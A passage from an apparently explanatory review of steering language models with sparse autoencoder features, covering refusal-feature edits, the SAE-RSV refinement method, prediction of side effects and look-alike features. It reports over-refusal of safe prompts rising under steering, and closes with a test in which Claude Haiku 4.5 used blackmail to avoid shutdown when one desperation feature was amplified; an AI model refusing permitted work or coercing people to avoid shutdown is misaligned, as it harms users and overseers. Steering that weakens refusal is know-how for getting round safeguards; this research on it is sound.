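| 4B, none | 68.5 | 3.2 | 40.5 | 4.4 | 76.0 | 0.8 |
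| 4B, refusal feature | 95.0 | 51.6 | 54.9 | 30.7 | 93.0 | 28.5 |

The feature increased refusal of unsafe prompts in both models, but in the larger one, with 4 billion parameters, it increased refusal of safe prompts even more. On XSTest, that model's refusal rate rose by 26.5 percentage points on unsafe prompts and 48.4 points on safe ones. Phi-3 had shown a similar trade-off.

As a control, adding a random feature to the 4-billion-parameter model lowered its measured refusal rate on the mixed unsafe prompts from 76.0% to 1.2%. He and colleagues attribute the drop to general disruption of the model, which suggests that phrase matching is a poor measure of compliance. Steering the refusal feature too strongly also reduced the measured refusal rate on unsafe prompts to nearly zero, presumably for the same reason.

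The study reports no scores on knowledge or reasoning tests, so the effect of these edits on those abilities is unknown. It also reports no results for steering with a dense direction, although it computed a refusal direction for each model to decide which layer to edit.

### Cleaning a dense vector with an SAE

Researchers don't have to choose between a dense vector and a set of features. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, start with a difference of means and use an SAE to correct it. Their method, SAE-RSV, works as follows:

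1. Compute a difference of means from 50 pairs of examples, one of each pair showing the target behaviour and the other its opposite.
2. List the SAE features that are more active on the examples of the behaviour.
3. Have a language model read each feature's description and judge whether it is relevant. Subtract the irrelevant features from the vector.
4. Search the rest of the dictionary for features with descriptions similar to the relevant ones, and add those to the vector.

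The result is still one dense vector, added at every token, so the method tests only whether an SAE can supply a purer direction.

Wang and colleagues tried this on Llama 3 8B with five behaviours, including sycophancy and a preference for immediate rewards. Refusal wasn't one of them. The table gives the percentage of replies that showed the target behaviour, averaged over the five:

| Method | Success rate (%) |
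|---|---|
| No steering | 37.6 |
| SAE features only, from an earlier method | 39.2 |
| Difference of means | 45.6 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 46.4 |
| Difference of means, irrelevant features subtracted | 49.2 |
| Difference of means, missing features added | 52.8 |
| SAE-RSV | 56.4 |

The dense vector beat the features alone, and the combination beat both. Adding missing features helped more than removing irrelevant ones, even though the language model had labeled about 104 of the features in a typical vector irrelevant and only about eight relevant.

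The improvement is probably smaller than reported. Each behaviour had only 50 test questions, so one answer changes the score by two percentage points. Wang and colleagues tuned the method's settings separately for each behaviour and don't describe a separate set of questions for tuning. On corrigibility, they report 98% for SAE-RSV and 86% for the difference of means. But SAE-RSV averaged about 90% across 25 combinations of settings, which would make the gain about 4 points instead of 12.

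It is also unclear how much SAE-RSV would improve a refusal direction. The method is designed for small samples, and on sycophancy it did as well with 10 pairs of examples as a difference of means did with 1,000. Harmful and harmless prompts are easy to collect, so a refusal direction can be computed from many examples. Relying on feature descriptions would also be risky, because a language model filtering features by them would probably remove many of the Llama features that Prakash and colleagues linked to refusal.

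Hiramatsu and colleagues removed a rejection component from the "unsafe" vector, which is closer to the problem. Wang and colleagues found little change in how repetitive the replies were, but their main results include no benchmark scores.

### Predicting what a feature will do

Knowing features' side effects in advance would help experimenters choose which ones to edit. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested whether these effects can be predicted for 300 features in each of four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia 70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The edit added a feature's decoder direction at the last token of Wikipedia passages.

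Duan measured two side effects of edits, instability and collateral change. An edit is unstable when it changes the model's predictions differently on different texts. Collateral change is the number of later-layer features the edit disturbs, relative to the size of its effect on the predictions. For a small edit, the change in a later feature depends on the dot product between the added direction and the direction that feature is sensitive to. A decoder direction that overlaps with many others should therefore disturb more features.

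Some simple statistics about a feature predicted these side effects fairly well, including how closely its decoder direction resembles its neighbours' and how strongly it directly affects the output words. For the number of later features disturbed, the rank correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.63 in Llama and 0.38 in Gemma (1 would be a perfect ranking). How often a feature is active was a much poorer predictor. The most useful statistic differed from model to model, so there is no general rule for identifying features with few side effects.

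The predictions from Duan's method also had some practical value. On new texts, Llama features predicted to be clean caused about 26% less collateral change than those predicted to be messy, but they were no more stable. In Gemma, the reduction was only about 4%. Each group had only 25 features, and the benefit was less reliable in Llama with a larger dictionary.

A method like this could have been useful in Phi-3, where amplifying one refusal feature did far more damage than amplifying another. However, Duan didn't study refusal features or ablation, and a disturbance in later features isn't the same as a loss of accuracy. A better test would be whether someone could predict, from the features alone, the difference between Gemma and Llama in Yeo and colleagues' tables of side effects.

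A preliminary note from Anthropic helps explain why features that look alike can behave differently. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, examined features from a cross-layer transcoder. This relative of the SAE learns to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLPs and can link a feature in one layer to its effects in several later ones. Two features seemed to represent the colour green. They were active on similar texts and favoured similar output words. When the researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

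The two features differed in what they fed into. The one that affected the answer about grass was connected to later features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other was connected to features for the numerical colour codes used in programming. Suppressing it did not change the answer about grass, but did change the answer when the researchers asked for green's code.

Goel and colleagues then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to be that one. A score of 0 meant that it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature most, 0.381 when it also saw the later features that each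 one was connected to, and 0.355 when it saw the output words that each one favoured as well.

The researchers deliberately made the groups hard by choosing features that looked alike, and ten groups is a small sample. But an SAE trained on refusals may well contain groups like these. One feature might be active when a text discusses refusing, another when the model is about to refuse, and both could have the same description. Goel and colleagues found a similar split among desperation features in Claude Haiku 4.5. They amplified several in a test where the model could use blackmail to avoid being shut down, and only one made the model use it.
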